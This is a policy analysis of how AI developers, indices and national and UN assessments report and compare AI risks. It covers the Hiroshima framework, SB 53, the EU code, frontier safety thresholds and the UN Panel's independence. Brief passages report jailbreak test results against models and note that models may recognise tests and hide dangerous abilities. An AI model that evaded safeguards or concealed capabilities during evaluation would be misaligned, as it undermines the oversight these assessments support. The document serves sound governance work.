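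The survey is weaker evidence than the reports. The researchers recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, and about half of those who answered knew of the framework but not in detail. The study discloses that Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings and that one author had since joined Amazon's cloud business. But the reports are public, so anyone can check the study's findings about them.

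The OECD's analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, covers the first 20 reports. Its summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, judges comparability more mildly, as "sometimes limited". It also finds that companies with consumer products tend to publish documents about their models, while those that sell to other businesses disclose much of the same information in contracts, a difference that page counts do not capture. A supplier to banks may therefore look secretive to the public even if it tells its customers a great deal.

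Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi's *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (2025) helps explain why the reports varied so much. It draws on interviews with people from 11 of the first 19 participants, mostly the staff who had written the reports. Some had written for governments or international bodies, others for business customers, the public or their own colleagues. Several did not know how much detail to give, or whether to describe a model or the whole company. The meanings of words such as "safety" and "quality" also varied between reports. The interviews covered only Japanese and American companies, and Anthropic was not among them.

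Many interviewees valued the work of preparing a report because it made departments agree on who was responsible for what. That may improve how a company manages risk, but it is a separate benefit from letting outsiders compare companies.

### Should anyone rank the reports?

At a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, Ema and colleagues showed participants and officials a sample ranking of the reports. Some participants objected strongly. Slides from Ema Lab, University of Tokyo (2025), record that many companies opposed any scoring that ignored differences between business models. The OECD's summary adds that ranking could penalise honesty and deter organisations from taking part. For example, a company that admits 3% of attacks get past its safeguards might score below one that calls its safeguards "robust" and gives no figure.

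The Tokyo researchers came to advise against simple rankings, citing Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people aim for it. If reports earned points for mentioning an ethics committee, companies would set one up whether or not it had any power.

These objections to a single score are fair, but the organisations raising them have an interest in avoiding a bad score. Bogen and colleagues note that companies may resist closer comparison if it would expose gaps in their practices, and that a company with better practices gains little from reporting if outsiders cannot see that they are better. A compromise is to let readers compare similar organisations' answers to one question, such as how each developer of frontier models decides whether to delay a release. This avoids adding up unlike things, and the search filters the study recommends would make such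 comparisons easier.

Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2025) argued that a common format for voluntary reports, written at each organisation's discretion, could make risk measures easier to compare. In the first round, the common format put answers side by side, but because organisations had discretion over their reports, they often answered different questions.

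### Version 2.0

In May 2026 the OECD launched a second version, which it said would provide comparable information and be easier for small companies to complete (OECD, 2026). The new version separates model developers, application developers and deployers, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. It also includes questions about AI agents. Several questions now combine tick boxes with space for an explanation, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice and then see what they mean by it.

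*Inside AI risk management* (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026) introduces the 31 reports that organisations submitted between June and September. *Governing agentic AI* (Russo and Choi, 2026) gives the first detailed figures, which are about AI agents. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy agents. Twenty of these report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and 8 describe assessing the whole system, including the tools, data and other software that an agent can reach.

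Such counts were hard to get from the first version, and they still need careful reading. An organisation that assesses the whole system but does not mention it counts the same as one that does no such assessment. Each organisation also counts once, whether it runs a few internal research agents or adds agents to thousands of products. The figure of 8 out of 26 does not show how many dangerous faults the assessments found.

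Comparing 2026 with 2025 is harder still, because only 16 of the 31 organisations reported in both years. Nine of the 15 newcomers were French, in a year when France held the G7 presidency and promoted the framework. A larger share of organisations may report a practice in 2026 simply because different organisations took part. Comparing only the 16 returning organisations, on the questions that did not change, would remove that problem.

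The reports don't cover all the leading developers, so a reader who wants to compare them all needs other documents. By 19 November 2026, nine organisations from the first round, including Amazon and SoftBank, had not submitted a new report. Meta and the French developer Mistral helped design the framework, but neither had published a report in either round, though Mistral had pledged to.

### Reports that a law or code requires

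Many developers publish a frontier safety framework, a policy that sets out which capabilities the company would consider dangerous, how it tests for them and what safeguards it would apply if it found them. In its November update, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with such a framework, more than twice as many as before 2025.

California's SB 53 has required these policies since January 2026 for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers must explain in their frameworks how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, choose safeguards, use outside assessors, protect model weights, respond to incidents and manage the risks of using models internally. They must review the framework every year and publish a justification for any material change.

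SB 53 also requires a transparency report for each new or substantially modified frontier model. All frontier developers must state basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. Because the law requires summaries, one company can publish pages of test results while another publishes a paragraph of conclusions.

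The EU's code of practice requires more detailed reports, but less of that detail becomes public. A company that has signed the code's safety chapter sends the AI Office a model report before it puts a model with systemic risk on the market. The report describes the model and explains why the company considers its risks acceptable and what would make that reasoning fail. It also contains evaluation results, random samples of the model's answers from those evaluations, and any reports by outside evaluators. The company has to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

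| | Hiroshima report | California framework | California transparency report | EU model report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Usually the organisation | The company's policy | One model | One model |
| Main content | Practices for managing risk | Thresholds, safeguards and governance | Basic facts and, from large developers, summaries of risk assessments | Evaluation results and the case for accepting the risk |
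| When | Yearly | Yearly review | At release | Before release, with later updates |
| Who can read it | Everyone | Everyone, with redactions | Everyone, with redactions | The AI Office; the public may get a summary |

The EU reports are the best suited to comparing models, since each covers a single model and includes test results. The AI Office can compare these reports directly, but buyers and journalists cannot. The office's comparisons still depend on how similar the companies' tests were. Meta declined to sign the code, which also limits comparison. The Californian documents are public, but companies can redact trade secrets and security details, and each company decides how to measure risk.

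The risks covered also differ. The EU code names four that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. California's definition of catastrophic risk has no category for manipulation. If a company describes manipulation tests in its EU report and omits them from its California report, the omission may reflect only this difference in scope.

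A company can reuse some of its evidence from one report in another. *Bridging frameworks* (Ségerie and Salter, 2026) reports that the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA compared version 2.0 of the Hiroshima questionnaire with the EU's rules. The Centre found that 80% of the questions concern matters the EU rules also cover, and that 58% of those questions align strongly or partly with the rules. That is about 46% of all the questions, so a company could not simply copy its answers from one document into the other.

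A compulsory template does not guarantee useful answers. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training data. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* mostly gave the summaries it assessed a C for transparency and a C or D for usefulness. These summaries are not risk reports, and the grades are the lab's own, but they suggest that companies can fill in a common template without saying much.

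### Would the same finding count as high risk everywhere?

Most frontier safety frameworks contain thresholds, but each developer writes its own, so the frameworks are less comparable than they look. The table below paraphrases the thresholds at which help with biological or chemical weapons called for stronger safeguards in the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

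| | OpenAI: "High" | Anthropic: "CBRN-3" | Google DeepMind: "CBRN uplift 1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Actors with low to medium resources |
| What the help leads to | They can create a known biological or chemical threat | They can create or obtain a weapon and also deploy it | Additional expected harm on a severe scale |
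| How much help | "Meaningful", compared with the tools available in 2021 | "Significant" | Enough to add that harm in the company's reference scenarios |

Suppose biology graduates in a trial try to plan how to produce a known, dangerous pathogen. In the group with only the internet, 20% write a workable plan, compared with 45% in the group that also has an AI model.

The same finding could count differently toward each company's threshold. OpenAI would probably have to class this model as High if it accepted that a workable plan enables someone to create the pathogen. The trial may even understate the model's help by OpenAI's standard, because it compared the model with today's internet, which offers more than the 2021 tools OpenAI uses as a baseline. The trial would not settle whether the model meets Anthropic's definition, because it did not test whether the graduates could deploy the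 weapon. Google DeepMind would also need to estimate how many people might try, how often they would succeed and how many victims there would be.

The companies' ranking can change depending on what a model is found to do. A model that helped only a well-funded state laboratory to design a new pathogen would not meet Google DeepMind's threshold, which concerns actors with fewer resources. OpenAI's higher threshold could apply, because it covered experts who develop novel threats, and so could Anthropic's, which covered state weapons programmes.

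OpenAI's choice of a fixed baseline also affects comparisons over time. If 20% of novices succeed with the tools of 2021, and each of three successive models raises this by 10 percentage points, the third model adds 30 points over the 2021 baseline but only 10 over its predecessor. A company that always compares a new model with the previous one might never report a large increase.

Three announcements from 2025 show how developers can describe similar judgements differently. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold. In July, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution, without definite evidence that it had reached that threshold. In August, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level, which the company sets below its threshold.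 All three companies were worried but unsure. A table of models that had definitely crossed their developer's threshold would have included none of the three, while a table of models released with precautions would have included at least two.

Common thresholds would help, but companies would first have to agree on whom the model helps, what it helps them do and what the alternative is. Until then, they could publish the result of a shared test next to their own verdict. Readers could then see whether two companies disagreed about the facts or about how much risk to accept.

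### Scores from outside

Researchers at Stanford and other universities compare what developers disclose about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. In the December 2025 edition, which covers 13 companies, IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

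The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* fell by 17 points to 41 in 2025 (Stanford University (2025) gives 40). This doesn't show an equally large fall in disclosure, because the researchers had added indicators, made several existing ones stricter, and scored four companies for the first time (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney). If those four had averaged 25, the other nine would have averaged about 48, so the newcomers would account for about 7 of the 17 points. Scoring the previous year's disclosures by the new rules would show how much of the remaining fall came from the rule changes.

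The companies also took part in different ways. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven that submitted their own reports, including IBM, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The researchers wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic and Mistral. A company that prepares its own report can disclose something new to gain a point, whereas the researchers can only use what they find.

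*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) placed all five members it scored from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in the middle of its ranking. It suggests that these large developers want to avoid a bad ranking but have little reason to seek a very good one.

The AI Safety Index covers more than disclosure. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, collects evidence on companies, and outside experts grade them in areas such as risk assessment, current harms and governance. In the latest edition, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), OpenAI led on risk assessment. Overall, Meta rose from sixth to fourth place and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades, with Mistral in last place.

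A ranking like this depends heavily on what the scorers choose to reward. Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), a score sheet for the companies' safety frameworks, shows how. One part asks whether a company has set a risk tolerance, meaning the level of risk it would accept. xAI scored 90% for stating its tolerance in words, 75% for putting it partly in numbers and 50% for putting it fully in numbers. The average is about 72%. This counts for 80% of the part, and the other 20% is for how the company arrived at its tolerance, where every company scored zero. The result for xAI is

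0.8 × 72% + 0.2 × 0% ≈ 57%

Meta scored 24% on the same part, and the other three companies scored between 3% and 16%. xAI was far ahead at stating how much risk it would accept, which is useful because outsiders can hold it to a number. But this part did not measure whether the risk from xAI's models was below that number. It made up 35% of the section on risk analysis and contributed about 20 of xAI's 31 points there. Meta still scored higher on the section, with 36 points.

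Critics object that such scoring rewards companies for disclosure rather than safety. A developer could publish everything about a dangerous model and score well on Stanford's index, while a cautious developer that published little would score badly. The index's creators reply that it measures transparency, not safety, and that they regard transparency as a precondition for holding developers to account. This defence is reasonable, but a company can still advertise a high score as proof of responsibility.

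The AI Safety Index partly meets the objection because its experts can mark down a promise they find unconvincing. But they still have to rely largely on what companies do and say about safety. OpenAI led in risk assessment because it ran a broad set of evaluations and worked with a variety of outside testers. The index came out in July 2026, around the time of the Hugging Face breach. The grade may still have been right, since a company can test more widely than its rivals and run some of its tests carelessly. But it would have misled a buyer who took it as a measure of how safely OpenAI ran those tests.

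Scorers could put more weight on outcomes if companies published them in a common form, such as the share of attacks that got past each company's safeguards in the same test. Scorers could also rate disclosure, safeguards and test results separately. A company that fully explained its weak safeguards would then score high on disclosure and low on safeguards.

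## How do national and global assessments reach their findings, and who answers for them?

Officials who don't have time to compare company reports can turn to assessments that combine the evidence. Two global assessments came out in 2026. The second edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) appeared in February, and the UN Panel released its preliminary report in July. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel.

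Even simple figures in the two documents are hard to compare. The February report states that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, while the July report states that over a billion use conversational AI. Both may be right, since use was growing. But the categories differ and both figures are minimums, so the gap between them doesn't show how much AI use grew in five months.

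### Two global assessments and the climate panel

The usual standard for such assessments is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has assessed climate research for governments since 1988. The UK government named the panel as an inspiration for the principles behind the International AI Safety Report.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel | Climate panel |
|---|---|---|---|
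| Mandate | From governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit: emerging risks of general-purpose AI | From the UN General Assembly: opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | From UN bodies and member governments: climate science, impacts and responses |
| Choice of authors | The UK chose the Chair, who leads over 30 writers | The Secretary-General recommends 40 members and the General Assembly appoints them | Elected scientists choose authors, mostly from government nominees |
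| Funding | UK government support | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund | Mainly voluntary payments by governments |
| Secretariat | AISI and Mila, a Canadian research institute | UN staff, coordinated by the UN's digital office | UN staff in Geneva |
| Review | Outside experts, then government nominees, senior advisers, companies and civil society | Discussion among members, with wider consultation to follow | Outside experts, then experts and governments |
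| Final say | The Chair and writers | The Panel | Governments accept the full report and approve its summary line by line |
| Disagreement | The report can note dissenting views | "Broad consensus"; members need not endorse every point | Authors grade their confidence in each finding |
| Cycle | Yearly, with shorter updates | Yearly, with thematic briefs | Six to seven years |

Governments have little control over the text of either AI report. For the International AI Safety Report, 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated an adviser, but the advisers gave only technical feedback and the writers decided what to do with it. The nominating countries include China but not the United States. Eighteen companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, also reviewed a draft. None of them is Chinese, although Chinese developers make many of the leading models that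 anyone can download.

The UN chose its Panel from more than 2,600 candidates. The UN General Assembly's founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), allows no more than two members to share a nationality or an employer, and none to work for the UN. The United States and China have two members each. The Panel had only three months between its first meeting and its report. In that time it met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online.

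The two reports also differ in who can demand an explanation if a finding is wrong. Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the International AI Safety Report, although according to its disclaimer the text does not necessarily represent his views. Governments can complain to him, but no rule requires him to appear before them. The report grew out of a series of AI summits, which still has informal governance and an ad hoc secretariat, according to Oxford Martin School's *The Future of the AI Summit Series*. The UK government (2025) promised to keep providing the report's own secretariat until countries agree on a permanent home for it. The strongest sanction is therefore probably for Britain to withdraw its staff or other countries to stop nominating advisers.

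The UN Panel has a more definite forum, the General Assembly. Its co-chairs can appear before the Assembly up to twice a year to report on their work and hear countries' views. Members serve three-year terms, and the Assembly may decide in its 2027–28 session whether the Panel continues in its present form. This comes close to Bovens's definition of accountability, since the Assembly can ask questions, judge and impose consequences. The Assembly acts only after publication, so it can hold the Panel to account without editing its findings.

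Agreement between the two reports may not be independent confirmation. Besides Bengio, two senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, are members of the UN Panel. The Panel also cites the International AI Safety Report for its statement that assurance of safety largely depends on developers' goodwill.

### What the climate panel's rules gain and cost

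The climate panel asks its authors to state how sure they are in standard terms. They rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among studies and experts as low, medium or high. From these two ratings they derive a level of confidence, from very low to very high. Where the evidence supports a probability, they can also use a likelihood scale:

| Term | Probability |
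|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

For example, the panel's 2021 report on climate science gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C for the long-term warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, with high confidence. "Likely" means the true value has at least a 66% chance of being in the range, and "high confidence" describes the quality of the evidence behind that judgement. If a later report uses the same terms, readers can see whether the range has narrowed or the evidence has improved.

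Neither AI report uses such a scale for its main findings. The UN Panel warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". A reader could take "may" to mean a chance of 1% or of 50%, and if next year's report uses the same word, nobody will be able to tell whether the Panel has become more worried. The International AI Safety Report calls it plausible that progress by 2030 will slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically, which covers nearly every possibility. However, its 2026 edition also gives more specific scenarios and forecasts, drawing on work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute.

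A likelihood scale would also have drawbacks. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a probability, so a percentage could make a guess look like a measurement. The word "unlikely" could mislead, because it includes a 30% chance of catastrophe, which most governments would consider alarming. The confidence scale would be easier to adopt. The Panel could, for instance, state with high confidence that models can recognise some tests, and give a low-confidence estimate of how often this hides a dangerous ability.

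The climate panel adopted its rules on conflicts of interest in 2011, after an outside review prompted partly by an error in its 2007 assessment, which had claimed that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. Authors disclose their interests on confidential forms that a standing committee reviews. Confidentiality may make experts more candid, and the committee can act on what they disclose. But the public can't see the forms, so it has to trust the committee.

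Line-by-line approval is the panel's best-known procedure. Government delegates discuss every sentence of the summary for policymakers and must reach consensus. The scientists who wrote the underlying report attend and can refuse changes that contradict it. The main benefit is that a government that has approved a sentence can hardly dismiss it later as the opinion of foreign scientists.

Governments can also use the procedure to remove what they dislike. In Berlin in 2014, some delegates feared that figures grouping countries' emissions by income would affect treaty negotiations, so delegates cut them from the summary on reducing emissions. The material stayed in the longer report, which far fewer people read. Approval does not guarantee accuracy either, because governments approve only the summary line by line, and the glacier error was in a chapter of the full report.

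Tony Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, he compares the UN Panel with the climate panel. He writes that the bloc wanted governments to give the UN Panel some administrative guidance, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The resolution left the Panel to write its own rules of procedure, whereas the climate panel's member governments decide its rules together, including those on conflicts of interest.

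A six-year cycle would be too slow to be useful for frontier AI. The UN Panel cites a doubling time of four to seven months for the length of tasks AI can complete. At that rate, the length grows 3- to 8-fold in one year and at least 1,000-fold in six. But most of the climate panel's cycle goes into writing and several rounds of review, and governments take only a week or two to approve the summary. Governments could therefore approve a short summary of the UN Panel's report every year without delaying the report much, though they might still weaken the summary.

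The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a compromise before the Panel existed. A council of governments would review the yearly report, footnote its disagreements, and approve the report by a two-thirds majority. A single country could record its objection but not block a sentence. The General Assembly did not adopt the idea.

### Has the UN Panel shown that it is independent?

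A week after the preliminary report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that the Panel had not explained how it secures its independence from companies or governments. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) stress that they have no evidence that anyone has captured the Panel, but they object that the public has to take its independence on trust.

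Their case is strong on money and personal interests. The Panel names its four donors but does not state how much each gave, whether the support was in cash or in kind, or on what conditions. Its report contains no declarations of members' interests. The founding resolution requires members to disclose conflicts when they are nominated and throughout their terms, and the United Nations' *FAQ*, written before the criticism, presents this as a safeguard. But neither document requires the UN to publish the disclosures or describes a committee that decides when a member must withdraw from a discussion. According to Oweke, four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Anyone can look up where a member works, but not whether a member owns shares in an AI company or advises one. Ukraine has also raised a concern about conflicts of interest, according to Digital Watch's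 *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

The Panel could follow the example of other scientific bodies in disclosing interests. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of its experts' declarations, and the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and in reports. Tucker and colleagues favour publishing each member's interests and want a standing committee like the climate panel's. In their article, they disclose that Dignum served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel. Tech Policy Press, which published the article, discloses grants from the Omidyar Network, one of the Panel's donors.

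The objection is weaker on government control. The critics say it is unclear whether states filter the Panel's findings as they do the climate panel's summaries. But according to the preliminary report, the Panel had full discretion over the report's content, and the United Nations states that the findings need no UN review or approval. Members have also promised not to take instructions from any government. The rules give governments no opportunity to edit the text, though informal pressure remains possible, particularly from states that could oppose a member's reappointment.

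Oweke writes that governments did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to serve as the Panel's secretariat and preferred to draw on several UN agencies. The office nevertheless coordinates the secretariat, with staff from other agencies. Because it has its own policy aims, Tucker and colleagues want a firewall between it and the scientific work. A partial firewall already exists, since three people from the United Nations University who helped edit and draft the report answered to the Panel on matters of substance. But the office also raises funds for the Panel, so donors could influence the scientists through it.

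The critics also object that the Panel smooths over disagreement, although its mandate includes documenting disagreement. In the disclaimer, members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" (presumably "unanimous" was meant), but it does not state who disagreed about what. The report does describe conflicting evidence, such as a fall of about 15% in the relative employment of young American workers in occupations exposed to AI, and Danish data that show almost no effect. It also lists subjects on which it cannot draw confident conclusions, including how far AI helps non-state groups to make biological weapons. But it does not record disagreement among the members themselves. If 25 members thought the danger from such weapons urgent and 15 thought it exaggerated, a government would want to know, and the phrase "broad consensus" would conceal the split.

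The International AI Safety Report has a clearer rule on disagreement. Its procedures, which the UK government published as *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, require writers to acknowledge where and why experts disagree, and allow the report to note dissenting views when attempts at consensus fail. The UN Panel writes its own procedures, so it could adopt the same rule without asking the General Assembly.

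Another complaint is that the Panel does not explain why it gives so much attention to frontier AI and catastrophic risk when existing systems already do harm. The preliminary report does cover present harms, in sections on languages, human rights, children and jobs. But the Panel has not published a method for choosing topics, so readers cannot tell whether the emphasis reflects the evidence or the interests of prominent members. This matters more for the thematic briefs, because the Panel can issue them on any subject and, as Oweke notes, they receive less scientific scrutiny. The Panel released its brief on the Hugging Face breach as an advance unedited version.

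### Relying on developers' evidence

Tucker and colleagues also accuse the Panel of relying on the kind of evidence it criticises. The Panel warns that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, yet its claims about what AI can do come from developers and organisations close to them. Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to explain how it corrects for this.

The evidence comes from organizations with different ties to AI developers. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that top scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 hard questions, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. That figure comes from Scale AI, a data company in which Meta bought a 49% stake in 2025. Epoch AI supplied the figures for two other tests, which show scores rising from 36% to about 95% on a set of graduate-level science questions and from 19% to 88% on FrontierMath, a mathematics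 test. The estimate of how fast task lengths double comes from METR's own tests. Epoch AI and METR depend on developers for access to some models, but neither sells models.

Other claims depend on a company's word. In a passage on models that anyone can download, the Panel warns of automated cyberattacks and cites, among other sources, Anthropic's account of an espionage campaign. Only Anthropic has the full records of that campaign. The case is also weak evidence about downloadable models, because the attackers used Claude, which cannot be downloaded. Anthropic also competes with the companies that make downloadable models.

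The Panel could not simply have used better evidence, because its mandate is to synthesise existing research and it has no power to make a company hand over logs or provide access to a model. Without evidence from developers, it would have little to report about how people misuse AI or how companies manage risk. A company's own policy document is also the best source for what the policy is.

An assessment could tell readers whether the evidence for each important claim comes from a developer alone, an outsider working with the developer's cooperation, or an outsider working without it. Readers could then allow for the likely bias, which can run in either direction. High scores in mathematics attract customers, while low scores on weapons tests spare the developer the cost of extra safeguards. Developers' figures may therefore overstate what AI can do in one part of an assessment and understate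 its dangers in another.

Selective publication can bias an assessment even when every published result is correct. Suppose developers run 40 tests of whether their safeguards hold, and the safeguards fail in 10. If the developers publish 27 of the 30 successes but only 3 of the 10 failures, an expert panel that reads everything available will find a failure rate of 10% instead of 25%. Careful review of the 30 published tests would not reveal the problem. The panel would need to know how many tests the developers had run, which is a good reason for governments to require developers to register tests before anyone knows the results.

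### National reports

Some governments run their own tests or supervise companies, so they can get evidence that an international panel cannot. But their reports cover very different questions. The table compares three official reports with a private one from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing that has published risk-monitoring reports since 2025.

| Report | What it measures | Who can question it |
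|---|---|---|
| UK: AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report | What frontier models can do, and how well their safeguards hold, in AISI's own tests | Parliament, through the minister responsible for AISI |
| Netherlands: the data protection authority's reports on AI and algorithm risks | Harms and weak controls in AI that Dutch people and institutions use | Parliament and the press; courts can review the authority's enforcement decisions |
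| United States: evaluations of Chinese models by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Performance, security and censorship in Chinese models, compared with American ones | Congress, through the Commerce Department |
| China: Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Report | Dangerous abilities and safeguards of Chinese and foreign models, combined in a risk index | Researchers, the companies it tests and the public |

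The Dutch authority's subject differs most from the others'. It coordinates the supervision of algorithms in the Netherlands, and its reports cover topics such as discrimination by government software. For its February 2025 edition, it tested nine chatbot apps that offered companionship or help with mental health. It found that some answers were harmful and that the apps hardly ever referred users in a crisis to professional help. A frontier model could have these same problems even if it did well in all of AISI's tests.

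The British and American reports are more alike, since both cover attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. In September 2025, the American centre reported that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. AISI measured how long its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that works on almost any harmful request. They found one for every system they tested, but it took them minutes for one model and several hours for another released six months later.

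These findings cannot be compared directly, because a model could resist a well-known technique 92% of the time and still give way within an hour to an expert who invents a new one. The American figure is more relevant to careless or unskilled misuse, and the British one to a determined attacker. Either institute could link the two findings by running the other's test on a model both had examined.

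The comparison within the American report is sounder, because one team gave all the models the same requests. But part of the gap could still come from filters that companies add when they run closed models on their own servers. The centre also belongs to a department whose job includes promoting American business, and the government had asked it to examine Chinese models. This does not make the result wrong, and because DeepSeek's models are free to download, researchers in any country can repeat the test and check the result without having to trust the centre's motives.

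Concordia AI's index has a different weakness. It rises when models become more capable and falls when their safeguards improve, so a more capable model with strong safeguards can score the same as a less capable model with weaker ones. Suppose an index multiplies a model's dangerous ability by the share of harmful requests it accepts. A model with an ability of 80 that accepts 10% of requests scores 8, and so does one with an ability of 40 that accepts 20%. The first model would be much more dangerous if someone stole it and removed its safeguards. A government therefore needs both components, and publishing them would also let it compare the safeguards with American results for the same models.

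Who can question an assessment, and how well, also differs by country. British MPs can ask a minister why AISI chose certain tests, but few of them could tell whether it ran the tests properly. DeepSeek has no standing in Congress, and a Dutch patient cannot question the American centre about a model used in a Dutch hospital. National accountability works for a government's own citizens, but people abroad who rely on its findings have to hope that someone in that country asks the right questions.

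### One global assessment or many national ones?

Governments could put their effort into a single global assessment, or each could publish its own report on a common template. A global assessment uses one method and one set of definitions, so readers do not have to reconcile 50 national reports. It also serves countries that could not produce their own. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mainly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. It adds that most advanced economies also lack the technical staff to understand the technology as it changes.

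National reports can draw on legal powers and local knowledge that the UN lacks. They can also reveal problems that don't show up in a global average. If a model answers safely 95% of the time for most users, but only 80% of the time in a language that 5% of its users speak, its global average is still above 94%. The Panel's second thematic brief, summarised in UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, notes that users can bypass safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data. It recommends test sets developed with native speakers, which countries can use to see how models perform for their own populations.

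Having several assessors also guards against mistakes, provided they work independently. Suppose each of five national institutes has a 30% chance of overlooking a serious danger. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that all five overlook it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. But if all five rely on the same company report and it omits the danger, they will all miss it. A common template would make their reports easier to compare, but it could make this problem worse if it required everyone to use the same source.

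Governments also have interests that can bias their assessments. One that hopes to attract AI companies may play down the risks of their models, and one that competes with another country's industry may exaggerate the risks of that industry's products. A global panel can reduce such biases by including members from many countries, though its members may share biases of their own. A government can also easily avoid an awkward subject by leaving a section of a template blank.

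Global and national assessments suit different components of risk. The hazard an AI model poses depends mostly on the model itself, which is much the same in Nairobi and Oslo. A few well-equipped institutes can test whether it can break into a computer network, check one another's results and publish them for everyone, so it makes little sense for 190 countries to run the same test separately. Exposure and vulnerability differ between countries, and national authorities are better placed to measure how many people use a chatbot for medical advice or how many hospitals have weak network defences.

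A template for national reports could therefore be short. Each country would accept the shared test results, report its own figures for use, weak points and known incidents, and explain how it produced each figure. Countries with enough staff would add tests in their own languages. The UN Panel could then combine the reports and point out where they conflict. The climate treaties have a similar arrangement, in which countries file national reports while the climate panel assesses the science.

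This division is imperfect because the hazard itself varies with language and with the tools that local companies connect to a model. It also requires the institutes that run the shared tests to have access to the newest models, and most of those institutes belong to a few rich countries. Smaller countries might reasonably ask for seats on the body that chooses the tests and for the right to have any test rerun.

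### The call for a framework within a year

At the close of an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to go beyond assessment and develop a multilateral framework to manage AI risks. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), which carries the UN's own news report, the framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and support for countries that need help to take part. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that he wants countries to develop the framework within a year and to be more open about serious incidents and near misses.

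The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common methods to evaluate and verify risks. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) also quotes him on the companies that build AI: "Power on this scale cannot go unaccountable." He compared them with the makers of aircraft and medicines, who had earned public trust because governments held them to account.

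None of the existing bodies could do all of this. The UN Panel may not recommend policies, and it has no inspectors. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the yearly UN meeting where the Panel presents its report, is for discussion and cannot make binding rules. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the plan.

The Panel's next annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The meeting's co-chairs will hold consultations to find priorities that governments share, and these will feed into the review at which the General Assembly may reconsider the Panel's terms. Countries could use that review to give the Panel a published method, rules on conflicts of interest and a more secure budget. Within a year, they could probably agree on a common format for reporting tests and incidents. Independent oversight will be harder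 because it requires access to models owned by companies in a few countries, above all the United States and China.

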